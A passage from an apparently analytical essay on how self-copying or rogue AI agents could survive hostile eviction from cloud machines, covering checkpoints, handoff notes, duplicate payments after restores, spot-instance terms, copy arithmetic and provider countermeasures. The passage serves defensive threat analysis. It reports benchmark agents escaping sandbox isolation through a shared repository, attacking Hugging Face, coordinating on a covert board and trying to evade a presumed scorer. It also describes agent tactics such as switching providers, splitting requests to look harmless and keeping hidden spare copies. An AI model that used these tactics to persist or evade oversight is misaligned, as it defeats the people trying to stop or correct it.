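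The weights were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the notes. An instance needs an average of 2.2 attempts to succeed at a 45% success rate, 1.6 at 61% and 1.2 at 84%. Centrum.cz reports that the set-up took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours. If every attempt took 40 hours, successful or not, the notes would cut the average time to a working copy from 89 hours to between 48 and 66.

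Notes would matter more if something kept interrupting these attempts. Suppose the device doing the work loses power at random, once a day on average, and restarts immediately with nothing saved. By the completion-time formula, a 28-hour set-up would take 53 hours on average, and a 51-hour one would take 177, more than a week. An instance that recorded each step after finishing it would avoid most of that delay, provided the half-configured device kept its files.

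The test compared instances that had notes with instances that had none, so it does not show how well notes replace a lost context. A successor with its predecessor's full conversation might have done better still. The job was also well suited to notes, because every generation had the same goal and a discovery about which software runs on a certain processor stayed useful. An agent taking over a half-finished project needs that kind of general knowledge, but it also needs to know the project's current state, and a wrong note about that could mislead it.

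Still, the result suggests that written notes can help agents recover from interruptions, which could also make them harder to stop. The model had only 9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, yet its notes helped the next instance. Centrum.cz describes the model as learning from its own failures, so the notes seem to have included at least some of its dead ends. Much larger models have shown similar behaviour without a researcher arranging it. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents left notes for one another during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

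### How far the copying went

The rest of the study drew more attention and more criticism. The researchers tried open-weight models in a simulated network of eight Android machines. Only GLM-5.2 could carry out every step of the copying, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limits the researchers acknowledged. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. The model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small to run it.

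Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their historical rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the set-up was engineered to succeed. His criticism of the copying trials is fair, but it barely weakens the notes result, which concerns only whether a model could get inference running.

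Running a model on such weak hardware also makes eviction more damaging. The researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 real TV boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 2,000-token handoff note would take about 85 minutes to write. If the model needed all 15 boxes and each lost power once a day at random, it would be interrupted every 96 minutes on average. It would often lose a box before finishing the note, so it would have to save the note line by line.

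### Agents that fit in a few text files

The essay *Personality self-replicators*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that some agents can spread much more easily than a model can because they need to save so little. Its main example is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that relies on an outside language model for its reasoning. A few text files, including SOUL.md, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another and total about 50 kilobytes. The rest is public software that any new machine can download.

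The essay describes how an agent called BobClaw might copy itself to the cloud host DigitalOcean, on instructions from its owner, Alice, while she is asleep. BobClaw uses her login to rent a virtual server, downloads OpenClaw to it, copies its own text files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and much the same goals. Nothing has gone wrong yet, since Alice asked for the copy. The worry is about agents that copy themselves with nobody in control, or that run scams to pay for their servers.

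An agent that has also kept a history and a to-do list will have more to copy, but by the essay's estimate the total is probably no more than a megabyte or so. A 10-megabit home connection can upload that in less than a second, but would take 12 hours to upload the 54 gigabytes of weights in the self-replication experiment by Air and colleagues. With so little to copy, the agent would lose little more from eviction than a cryptominer does. The essay also applies the evolutionary argument to these copies, since an agent can easily vary them by editing its files or combining them with another agent's.

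The obvious weakness is the reliance on an outside model, since fifty kilobytes of personality can do nothing without one. Replying to a comment on *Personality self-replicators*, someone who appears to be its author says this threat differs from ordinary self-replication because the agent has no model under its own control. They expect the early cases to use one of the leading commercial models through an API. The company that serves the model could then look for such agents among its customers and block them.

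According to the essay, the agent can switch to another provider or split its requests into pieces that look harmless. Switching has become easier as companies such as Featherless have begun to host open-weight models, because the agent only has to change the address and key in its settings. It also needs an account with the second provider and a way to pay, preferably arranged before the first provider cuts it off. An agent that runs an open model itself avoids this dependence, but it again has weights to move.

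It is also unclear how much of an agent the files preserve. A different model may behave differently with the same SOUL.md, and a weaker one may be unable to do the job at all. According to the essay, it is very uncertain how capable and reliable OpenClaw agents are, and both vary with the underlying model. An agent that moves to a cheaper model after a ban could keep its name and stated goals but no longer be able to earn its rent.

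Personality files don't preserve work in progress, even if the new instance runs the same model. If BobClaw had spent three weeks selling custom software, its personality files would give a new instance the same manner and ambitions, but the new instance would not know which customers had paid or what BobClaw had promised them. An agent that wants only to keep existing can do without those records, but to continue the business, the new instance would also need the order book, code and correspondence, copied off the old server before the eviction and kept somewhere a defender hadn't found.

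## What can a checkpoint not bring back?

Restoring a checkpoint returns the agent to an earlier state but doesn't undo its effects on the outside world. If the agent goes back to its state at ten o'clock, an email it sent at five past ten is still in the recipient's inbox, and the agent has no memory of sending it. A more complete snapshot of the machine wouldn't help, because the inbox is on someone else's computer.

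### Paying twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent's framework, a ready-made library for building harnesses, saves checkpoints automatically.

1. The framework saves a checkpoint just before the transfer.
2. The agent makes up a random reference number, and the bank completes the transfer.
3. The agent asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service sends back a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
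4. The framework restores the checkpoint. The agent sees a payment it has yet to make, invents a new reference number and pays again.

Bob now has $1,000, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers. Bob caused this crash deliberately, but an eviction at the same moment would have had the same effect.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The agent paid twice in each of the ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The experiment was small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

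### Why the usual remedy fails

Payment companies already protect customers against accidental repeats with idempotency keys, identifiers that let a service recognise a request it has seen before. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer's software generates a random key and sends it with the request, and Stripe stores the result under that key. If the connection fails and the software resends the request with the same key, Stripe returns the stored result and doesn't charge the card again.

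The protection depends on the second request matching the first. A language model writes its request again after a restore, and small rounding differences in the graphics processor can change the text even with random sampling turned off. If the model generates a new key, the service treats the request as a new payment. If it keeps the key but changes the amount, Stripe returns an error, which prevents a second charge but leaves the agent to work out what happened.

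Models rarely change a key that they can still see. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, and made requests fail in ways that left the agent unsure whether they had succeeded. In tests where every service accepted keys, agents reused the original key in 432 of 434 retries, and none of those 432 caused a duplicate. These agents had kept their context, whereas the agent that paid Bob twice had been restored to a checkpoint from before its key existed. A harness could therefore prevent many repeats by saving the key to outside storage before it sends the request.

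The key also has to stay valid until the agent returns. Stripe's keys can expire after 24 hours, and *Idempotent requests* gives a limit of 30 minutes for Chargebee, a billing service. After two hours of downtime, Chargebee would treat a repeated request as new even if the agent had saved the right key. Many other services don't accept keys. When Li added keys to every action that needed one, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%.

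### What the frameworks do

Zheng and colleagues also collected bug reports from 12 agent frameworks and coding assistants, and found that none of the 12 guaranteed an outside action would happen exactly once. They list at least 45 reports, including some of CrewAI sending emails again and of the automation tool n8n repeating charges. A maintainer of LangGraph, another framework, confirmed the problem and said its design made a fix difficult. Bug reports can't show how often this happens, and some of these involved no restore.

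*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks without a language model, so any repeated steps came from the frameworks' own software. LangGraph didn't repeat finished work after a pause for human approval, but it did after Khan forcibly killed the program. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. When two machines resumed the same paused job at once, both carried out the waiting action in all ten trials. An operator who starts a replacement agent before the old one has stopped could cause the same duplication.

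Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model compares the amount and recipient in each new request with that record, ignoring details that normally change, such as reference numbers. If the request means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the old result without acting again. If the meaning has changed, it blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the job. It also warns an agent that is about to reuse a spent credential.

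This would stop the second payment to Bob, as long as the record survived the crash. But Zheng and colleagues have tested only the problem, and they have not built the remedy. The model that does the comparing could also make mistakes, such as treating a second $500 that the user owed Bob as a repeat.

### How often a restore breaks continuity

In *Safe to Resume?* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues, a separate team from Crab's, looked for mismatches inside the agent as well as outside it. They sorted checkpointing systems into three classes by whether they restore the framework's own records, the project files or the whole sandbox. They ran 347 tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 runs in total, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run.

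| What went wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something the agent needed | The conversation mentions a finished file that the new sandbox lacks | 67.2% |
| Saved parts came from different moments | The notes say the tests passed, but the files are from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The world had changed | A list of recipients includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
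| The agent did something different the second time | A random selection of tests misses a fault that the first selection found | 67.7% |
| An outside action had lost its record | The agent orders a second cloud credential and loses track of the first | 2.3% |

These figures count mismatches that could have changed a task's outcome, so two-thirds of the tasks did not necessarily fail. E2B, the only system that restored the whole sandbox, never left out needed state or combined parts from different moments, but its agents still did something different the second time in half of their runs.

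The figure of 2.3% for lost outside actions is low because most of the tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments. It is reassuring for agents that write code, but it is weak evidence about agents that handle money.

### What a log can and cannot settle

If the harness logs each action in outside storage, the replacement agent can see what its predecessor did after the last checkpoint. Suppose an agent makes one payment an hour, at random times, and saves a checkpoint every 3 minutes. An eviction comes 90 seconds after the last checkpoint on average, so the chance that the replacement has no record of a payment is about 1 in 40. If the harness also logs each payment within two seconds, the chance falls to 1 in 1,800.

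Some risk remains because an agent acts and records the action in separate steps, as *L3M* (2026) points out in describing an agent harness built around a log. If the agent acts first, a crash between the steps can make it repeat the action. If it records first, it may skip an action it never took, because the log already lists it. Wu and colleagues caused crashes between the two steps in 96 jobs involving payments, messages and changes to online resources. Recovery failed in 90 of the 96 jobs when the agent acted first and in 93 when it recorded first.

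Writing to the log both before and after the action works better. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe et al., 2026) describes a system built at Meta whose agents record what they intend to do, do it, and then record the result. If a replacement agent finds an intention with no result, it knows that the action may not have finished. It can then check what happened, perhaps by listing recent payments, and finish the action or undo it. This recovery relies on a language model's judgement, so the paper doesn't guarantee that it restores a clean state.

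Li found that checking before retrying doesn't always prevent duplicates. When an action had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they caused duplicates in 56% of runs, because the agents checked, found nothing and tried again, and then both requests arrived.

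Li proves that checking can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request may take. Until a delayed request arrives, it looks the same as one that has failed, so an agent that always retries in the end will sometimes retry a request that is only delayed. Waiting two minutes was enough in 99% of runs when requests took 90 seconds, but waiting an hour was enough in only 84% when they took between 40 seconds and two hours.

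Downtime can help here, because a request that takes 90 seconds to arrive will have done so before an agent returns from a ten-minute interruption. But a rogue agent has no human operator to ask what happened. Li's agents did, and the strongest models asked in 87% of runs where they had no way to check for themselves. A rogue agent may also not notice that anything went wrong. Li's agents reported the job as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate, and a successor that reads such a report has no reason to look for the mistake.

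### What expires during downtime

A checkpoint can also bring back things that are no longer valid. AWS's *Improving startup performance with Lambda SnapStart*, which covers a service that starts programs from snapshots, warns about network connections, temporary credentials, timestamps and identifiers that were meant to be unique.

Restoring a saved login can cause more trouble than an ordinary expiry. Many online services give software a short-lived access token and a refresh token that can be exchanged for a new access token when the old one expires. Some services also replace the refresh token at each exchange, so each one works only once. If a used refresh token reappears, the service can't tell whether a thief or the rightful user sent it. The IETF, which sets internet standards, says the service will then revoke the current refresh token too. The login provider Ping Identity revokes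 every token descended from the reused one.

An agent restored from a checkpoint taken before its last token refresh would send the old refresh token and lock itself out. It would then need a new authorisation, often from the account's owner, whom a rogue agent may not be able to ask. The agent can avoid this by saving each new refresh token outside its checkpoints as soon as it arrives. But the IETF also recommends that unused refresh tokens expire after a while, so a saved one may expire during a long interruption.

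Restoring a checkpoint also causes trouble with single-use approvals. If an agent uses a manager's approval and then returns to an earlier checkpoint, it still has the approval but doesn't remember using it. In the *ACRFence* experiments, a service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again in both attempts. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected it. An honest agent would then have to ask the manager again.

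Opportunities can also expire while an agent is down. With an eviction every 4 hours on average and 10 minutes of downtime after each, an agent is down 4% of the time and misses about 4% of the events that need an immediate response. It misses about 2% of offers that stay open for five minutes, and none that stay open longer than its downtime. If the downtime is two hours, the agent is down a third of the time. Customers may buy elsewhere and requests from other programs may time out, but the restored conversation still shows them as waiting for an answer.

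Repeated or outdated work causes a cryptominer much less trouble. If it repeats a share or submits one for a block that the network has already moved past, the pool rejects the share and the miner carries on with a current job. The miner loses only the work that went into that share, and nobody has to repair an account or apologise to a customer.

### Which work suffers most

Some jobs tolerate these problems much better than others. The table runs from the least sensitive to the most.

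| Kind of work | Cost of repeating an action | Cost of ten minutes away |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and analysis | A little computing | Almost none |
| Coding | Usually none, because the repository shows what is already there | Almost none |
| Sending messages | Duplicates that the agent can't take back | Usually small |
| Running a business | Double orders, payments or refunds | Small each time, but it grows with the number of customers |
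| Negotiation | Contradictory offers and lost trust | Sometimes the whole deal |
| Trading | Twice the intended purchase or sale | Losses if prices move while nobody is watching |

Balakrishnan and colleagues support the broad division. They consider recovery manageable for an agent that works on a code repository, but daunting for one that acts on many live services. The order of the last three rows is a judgement based on how those jobs work, since none of these experiments tested a trader or a negotiator. An agent that trades can at least check its holdings with the exchange, although it can't go back and trade at a price it missed, whereas a negotiator may not even be able to find out how much harm its silence did.

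Eviction disrupts a rogue agent's self-copying less than many of its other jobs. If the agent repeats a copy it had already made, the result is an extra agent, which may not be a setback, although a forgotten rented server still costs money. Eviction disrupts earning money more if the work depends on customers, counterparties or live prices. Frequent eviction might therefore reduce a rogue agent's income well before it stopped the agent from spreading. The effect would be weaker if the agent sold finished pieces of code, because it could save each piece before delivering it.

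## How does hostile eviction differ from losing a spot instance?

Engineers built most of the recovery systems described so far for crashes and preemptions, and these systems work well partly because a customer loses so little in a preemption. The large cloud companies document what the customer loses and keeps.

### The terms of a spot instance

AWS warns customers two minutes before it takes a spot machine back, and recommends that they check for the warning every five seconds (*Spot Instance interruption notices*). Google Cloud allows up to 30 seconds for shutting down (*Spot VMs*), and Microsoft gives 30 seconds' notice (*Use Azure Spot Virtual Machines*). All three companies promise only a best effort, so a program may get less time or none.

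AWS deletes the machine and its main disk by default, according to AWS's *Why did Amazon EC2 interrupt my Spot Instance?*, but customers can choose to keep the disk. They can also have AWS stop the machine instead of deleting it. The attached storage volumes then survive, and AWS restarts the machine automatically when capacity returns, according to AWS's *Behavior of Spot Instance interruptions*.

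| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 minutes | Up to 30 seconds, plus 2 minutes with an option still in preview | 30 seconds |
| Default fate of the machine | Deleted | Stopped | Stopped |
| Default fate of the disks | Main disk deleted | Persistent disks kept | Kept |
| Published frequency | Under 5% on average | "Generally low" | An hourly rate for each type of machine |
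| Coming back | Automatic for a stopped machine, once there is capacity | As often as the customer likes, if there is capacity | Possible if there is capacity |

The published frequencies are hard to compare because they don't all cover the same period. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* gives the 5% without a period. pkg.go.dev's *spotadvisor* (2024), the manual for a tool that reads AWS's data, quotes a definition based on the past month, with bands from under 5% to over 20%. Microsoft's rates are hourly, and at the 10% in its example, a machine would have a 57% chance of eviction within 8 hours. If AWS's 5% is the chance of losing a machine over a month, most AWS spot machines run far longer than the four hours assumed in the earlier examples.

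Finding a machine can be harder than keeping it. *ShuntServe* reports six days of monitoring in one AWS region in March 2026. Spot machines with H100 graphics processors, which suit very large models, were available 28.64% of the time, and machines with the newer B200 were never available. Less powerful machines were easier to get and were often available when the most powerful ones weren't.

### How model servers use the notice

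A model too large for one machine runs on several, each holding part of it. If one disappears, the others have to stop, and the KV cache for every request in progress is lost. Miao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *SpotServe*, described what they believed was the first system to handle this on spot instances. When a notice arrives, SpotServe works through four steps:

1. It chooses a new way to divide the model among the machines that will remain.
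2. It gives each machine the part that overlaps most with what that machine already holds, so that as little as possible has to cross the network.
3. It keeps generating text until the remaining notice is only just long enough for the transfer.
4. It moves the KV cache first and the weights afterwards, starting with the model's first layers, which can begin work while the rest arrive.

Miao and colleagues tested this by replaying two 20-minute stretches of real spot availability on AWS. They compared SpotServe with two simpler systems by measuring the delay that 99% of requests stayed within. For their largest model, with 30 billion parameters, this delay was up to 2.4 times as long as SpotServe's in the system that restarted every machine after each change, and up to 9.1 times as long in the system that dropped the broken group of machines and sent its requests elsewhere. Spot instances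 also cut the cost by up to 54% compared with ordinary instances. But if a machine disappears before the transfer is complete, SpotServe has to abandon the cache and compute it again.

ShuntServe avoids that risk by never moving the cache. It keeps the text of each request and the answer so far, and the new group of machines recomputes the cache from them. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a system that does the same. In ShuntServe's tests, recomputing was usually faster than transferring the cache, but it took about 10% longer for a 70-billion-parameter model with 64,000 tokens of context, even on the faster processors.

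ShuntServe also prepares the replacement machine while the old group is still working. This takes 111 seconds on average, including 42 seconds to get the machine. AWS's two-minute notice is long enough for that, so service hardly pauses. With 30 seconds' notice, service would pause for about 81 seconds.

The test of both techniques covered the most disrupted 50 minutes of the six-day record. Ordinary instances running Llama-3.1-70B completed 1.23 requests a second, and spot instances with no protection completed 0.85. Keeping the finished part of each answer raised the spot rate to 0.92, preparing the replacement early raised it to 1.03, and doing both raised it to 1.12. Preparing early gained more than twice as much as saving the work, and it is the one of the two techniques that depends on notice.

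*Efficiently Executing High-throughput Lightweight LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) describes scientific clusters that lend out idle machines and take them back instantly, without warning. It argues that this makes traditional ways of saving state ineffective, which is true only of systems that wait for a warning before they save.

### What a defender can take away

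A customer that loses a spot instance usually gets some notice, keeps its account, storage and credentials, and can rent another instance immediately. An agent facing hostile eviction may lose all of these advantages, and each loss sets it back in a different way.

An agent evicted without notice mainly loses more work. The contract tracker ConductAtlas quotes a clause that lets AWS suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably finds a security risk, so the warning and the suspension can arrive together. An agent that saves every 3 minutes then loses 90 seconds of work on average. An agent that waits until the end to write a handoff note loses much more, because it has no time to write one. At 50 tokens a second, a 2,000-token note takes 40 seconds, which fits within AWS's usual two-minute spot notice but not Microsoft's 30-second one. The agent also can't prepare a replacement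 early, which adds a few minutes of downtime.

Losing the account adds much more downtime than losing only a machine. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down everything running in a project, the container for a customer's machines and files, and locks its users out. If Google suspends a user who is the only owner of a project, it suspends that project too. After a preemption, the agent can start a new machine with one command, but after a suspension it first needs another account and a way to pay. With an eviction every 4 hours, perfect checkpoints and 10 minutes of downtime after each eviction, the 8-hour job takes 8.3 hours on average. If the agent also loses its account at each eviction and needs a day to open another, the job takes 56 hours. Any prepaid credit the agent can't recover also adds to what it pays for its machines.

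If the checkpoints are in the same account, an agent loses far more work in a suspension than in a preemption. After a preemption, it can attach the old disk or download its last checkpoint. Google tells suspended customers they have to appeal to regain access to their data, and a rogue agent's appeal is unlikely to succeed. An agent 40 hours into a job, with a checkpoint every 3 minutes, would lose an average of 90 seconds of work in a preemption and all 40 hours in a suspension.

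Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent use other services. They stay valid after a preemption, so a restored agent can keep using those services. In a hostile eviction, a defender who finds the credentials on the machine can have the services cancel them. The restored agent would then remember its customers and unfinished orders but be unable to contact the customers or complete the orders, which means more downtime and missed opportunities. If the agent uses a hosted model, cancelling its API key stops it until it gets another.

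The freedom to rent again affects how often evictions happen as well as how long they last. Google lets customers run software that keeps trying to recreate preempted machines until it succeeds. A capacity shortage also has nothing to do with what the customer was running, so the next machine is no more likely to disappear than the last. After a hostile eviction, however, the provider knows what to look for. If it recognises the agent sooner each time, the average time between evictions falls, which hurts an agent without usable checkpoints most.

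### The durable store as a target

Checkpoints are worth much less than the earlier calculations suggested if a defender can also reach the durable store that holds them.

Suppose evictions come at an average rate of r per hour, and each has a probability q of destroying the store too. The agent saves continuously, so an eviction that spares the store costs it no work. Evictions that destroy the store come at a rate of qr, and each sends the agent back to the beginning. The completion-time formula therefore applies with qr in place of r, and a job with W hours of work needs an average running time of

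(e^(qrW) − 1)/(qr).

For a 40-hour job with an eviction every 4 hours, this gives the following times, before adding any downtime.

| Chance that an eviction also destroys the store | Average running time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 10% | 69 hours |
| 25% | 179 hours |
| 50% | 49 days |
| 100% | 10 years |

A defender who reaches the store even a quarter of the time makes this job take more than four times as long. The effect is weaker for short jobs, because the agent often finishes before the defender finds the store. At the same 25% rate, an 8-hour job would need 10.4 hours of running time.

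A store can also be more useful to defenders intact than destroyed. Google waits nine months before it marks a suspended project for deletion, so the agent may lose access to its files long before they disappear, and an investigator with the right authority could study them in the meantime. A log complete enough for a new instance to resume from would show what the agent was doing, which accounts it used and whom it was paying. A log of intentions, like the one Balakrishnan and colleagues designed, might also show what it was about to do. If the store is still in use, each new instance has to contact it before resuming, and the company that runs the store can see where the request came from.

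An agent's notes are small, though, and easy to copy. The essay on personality self-replicators put an agent's files, history and to-do list at about a megabyte, which can be stored without a graphics processor. If a defender freezes one copy, the agent may still have another. It is less likely to have a spare copy of stolen, unpublished weights, which are far larger.

This reply is convincing about preserving notes, but less so about using them. A spare copy is only as recent as its last update, and relying on a week-old copy of a business's order book may lead to the duplicate orders and broken promises described earlier. Each extra copy is also one more place where investigators might find the whole history. Even if the notes survive, some program or person still has to find a machine, fetch them and start a new instance, so a defender who stops every running instance may not need to find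 every file.

### The arithmetic of copies

An agent's chance of surviving eviction depends less on how many copies it has than on how many of them have to be removed separately. If an agent has five copies and a defender has an independent 50% chance of removing each one, the defender removes all five about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If all five are under one account that the defender has a 50% chance of closing, the defender removes them all half the time. If they are split between two such accounts, and the closures are independent, the chance is 25%.

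Even routine evictions are often correlated. AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions* explains that if a customer requires several instances to run as a group, AWS ends them all when it can no longer meet that requirement. A shortage of one type of graphics processor can also remove every machine of that type at once, which is why ShuntServe mixes several types.

Investigators can create the same effect by finding what the copies have in common. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they find a record listing every copy and remove them all, and that otherwise each copy has an independent 50% chance of removal. With five copies, the chance of losing all of them rises from about 3% to about 13%. With 20 copies, it would still be about 10%, because extra copies don't protect against a discovery that exposes them all.

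The timing of evictions also matters because surviving copies can replace lost ones. The table compares two campaigns against five copies. Each round has an independent 50% chance of removing each remaining copy. In the slow campaign, any survivors rebuild to five between rounds. In the fast campaign, all the rounds finish before survivors can replace any lost copies.

| Rounds | Chance of removing all five, slow campaign | Chance of removing all five, fast campaign |
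|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 24% |
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 10 | 27% | 99.5% |

Ten rounds of eviction would almost certainly remove the agent if they all happened in one afternoon, but probably not if they were spread over ten weeks. Frequent evictions still cost the agent money, delay its work, and may stop it from finishing long jobs, but they don't remove it as long as one copy can restore the others.

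How fast an eviction campaign has to be depends on how long the agent takes to replace a lost copy. An agent that uses a hosted model and already has a spare account could be running again within minutes. One that has to download GLM-5.3 over a 1-gigabit connection needs more than 100 minutes, so a defender could spread the same campaign over an hour and still finish in time. Measures that slow replacement therefore help the defender even if they remove no copies.

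Real campaigns would be harder for the defender than this. The calculation assumes that the defender knows about all five copies, whereas METR's threat model assumes that the authorities can't find the hidden clusters. A copy that nobody has found survives every round. The copies might also be hosted by several companies in different countries, which would all have to act at about the same time.

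### What providers can do

Cloud companies already have most of the tools for hostile eviction because they use them against cryptominers and hijacked accounts. But almost all of them also affect some innocent customers.

| Measure | What it costs a rogue agent | What it costs legitimate customers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting only the machine | Minutes of downtime | Little, if they save their work |
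| Suspending the account and its storage | Long downtime, plus any work not saved elsewhere | An outage for anyone wrongly suspended |
| Cancelling keys and passwords | Downtime and missed opportunities | Failures until they have installed new ones |
| Checking identity and payment before renting out machines | More downtime after every ban | Slower sign-up, and exclusion of people without the right documents or cards |
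| Giving less notice of preemptions | A few minutes of work and downtime | Worse service for everyone who relies on spot instances |
| Acting together with other companies | A higher chance of losing every copy | A mistake can cut a customer off everywhere at once |

Shortening the notice period looks like a particularly poor tradeoff. It would barely affect an agent that saves checkpoints often, but an honest company running a model on spot machines would lose the two minutes it uses to prepare replacements. Identity checks are more promising because they slow an agent's return after every ban, while an honest customer usually goes through them once.

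Suspending an account together with its storage does the most damage to a rogue agent, but also to a customer suspended by mistake. Mistakes can outnumber correct suspensions when rogue agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a provider's million accounts belong to rogue agents, and its detector flags 99% of these but also one in a thousand honest accounts. The provider would suspend 99 rogue accounts and about 1,000 honest ones, so about nine in ten suspensions would be wrong.

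Google Cloud tells customers that it tries not to disrupt critical work when it acts against abuse, but some customers on its developer forum describe serious disruption. In *Project suspended for 14+ days due to "abusive activity consistent with hijacking"*, one writes that a project serving real customers had been down for more than a week, although its owner had replaced every key and appealed. In *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining*, the operator of a live-entertainment website denies mining and says the suspension has locked them out of the logs they need to investigate. These posts illustrate how a lockout that stops an intruder can also stop the owner from cleaning up afterward. Nobody has verified either account, and forums attract people with complaints, so the posts don't show how common such mistakes are.

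Freezing an account's files is therefore better than deleting them. The agent loses access either way, but freezing lets an honest customer who wins an appeal get everything back, and it preserves evidence for investigators. The main harm to the customer is then the outage, which the provider can shorten by reviewing appeals quickly. A provider could also give a suspended customer read-only access to its logs, although that would also help a rogue agent recover its state.

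Cloud providers leave some evictions to the companies that build on them. If a business on AWS learns that one of its own users has caused a breach of the AWS customer agreement, it must suspend that user's access immediately. A company that hosts agents on AWS would therefore have to act against a rogue agent itself, and may be able to stop it without cutting off other customers.

### How seriously to take the threat

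Some security specialists doubt that defenders will ever need to plan campaigns like this. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) argues that fears of self-copying AI rarely account for how computers and their security work, or for the economics. An agent needs computing power, storage and money before it can copy itself, and a language model needs particular graphics processors that most computers don't have. Rohlf considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term.

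Rohlf's best evidence is the history of computer worms, programs that break into machines and copy themselves from one to the next. Early worms could reach more than a tenth of the internet's computers within hours. They became much rarer from the 2010s on, as companies fixed vulnerabilities faster, operating systems became harder to exploit and defenders learned to disrupt outbreaks in progress. Attackers also began to save their best vulnerabilities for spying and sabotage rather than waste them on noisy worms. A worm is tiny, carries no working state and runs on ordinary processors. If defenders could contain worms, they should have an easier time with agents that also need accounts, durable storage and access to a model.

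Part of this argument is out of date. Rohlf wrote in 2024 that no existing model had the hacking skills that replication would require, but Air and colleagues have since reported agents that hack other machines and copy a model to them. The worm comparison also leaves out that an agent can look for another vulnerability when the first stops working, while an ordinary worm keeps using the one its programmer chose. Rohlf thought that the threat of arrest would not deter an AI agent, because "there is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers". If he is right, defenders have to take away what the agent needs to run.

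His point about hardware still applies to large models. H100 spot machines were available less than a third of the time and B200 machines never were, so a rogue agent that needed them might have to wait days or pay full price, even if nobody was looking for it. Scarcity gives much less protection against agents running smaller models. ShuntServe ran Qwen3-32B on more widely available processors and completed 5.12 requests a second despite frequent preemptions, compared with 5.19 on ordinary instances. Scarce processors are no obstacle to an agent that uses a hosted model.

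## What happened when real agents were stopped or reset?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. Over several days, many of these agents had their containers reset, and a large share stopped at the same moment. The incident therefore provides some evidence about how working agents cope with losing state.

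The most detailed public account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 agent transcripts. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and warn that it made mistakes they may not have caught.

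OpenAI launched the agents and supplied their machines, and nobody was testing eviction. So the agents never had to find or pay for a replacement machine, which an evicted agent would need even if it had checkpoints.

### A store outside the sandbox

OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent in its own sandbox. But the agents all fetched software from the same internal repository, and they discovered they could leave messages for one another there. Between 8 and 13 July, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this improvised message board. Anything an agent posted remained available after its sandbox was gone, so the board also served as persistent storage.

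The board was a poor place to keep a backup. Each entry could hold only a short piece of text, so agents had to split a file across about 180 entries on average. Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files but could decode only 77% of them. Most of the rest were incomplete or damaged, so an agent that kept its only backup on the board had a fair chance of losing it.

The board still let one agent take over another's work. About ten hours after the first message, a newcomer announced that it had the same task as the board's founder and much more of its budget left. The founder posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer learned from the file that the founder had already inspected a piece of source code, and decided not to repeat the inspection. It later organised hundreds of agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work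 that originated with the newcomer.

In the handover, the founder also passed on a mistaken belief to the newcomer. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers, but they thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained that way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, so the shortcut would have worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. They could not easily have discovered the error, because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, and it could not come back to report its score.

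This is good evidence that a new instance can use its predecessor's notes, but the handover was easier than it would be after an eviction. The founder remained available to answer questions for hours after it wrote its file.

Another case came closer to an unplanned loss. A file that a team needed disappeared from shared storage, and the agent responsible for it did not respond. A teammate checked that its own copy worked but hesitated to upload it because the team had agreed that only the owner should do so. It looked up how other agents had handled a similar absence, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it. The team recovered because a second agent happened to have a copy and could work out what the absent owner would have wanted.

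### What the resets did

Early on 9 July, an agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted, and asked whether others had seen this too. The agents became interested because a restart seemed to have revived a target program, which some of them hoped to exploit. One agent volunteered to try to cause a reset and said it would report back. When it hadn't reported back ten minutes later, the others declared the loss permanent and told everyone not to repeat the experiment. The volunteer's transcript ends just after its attempt.

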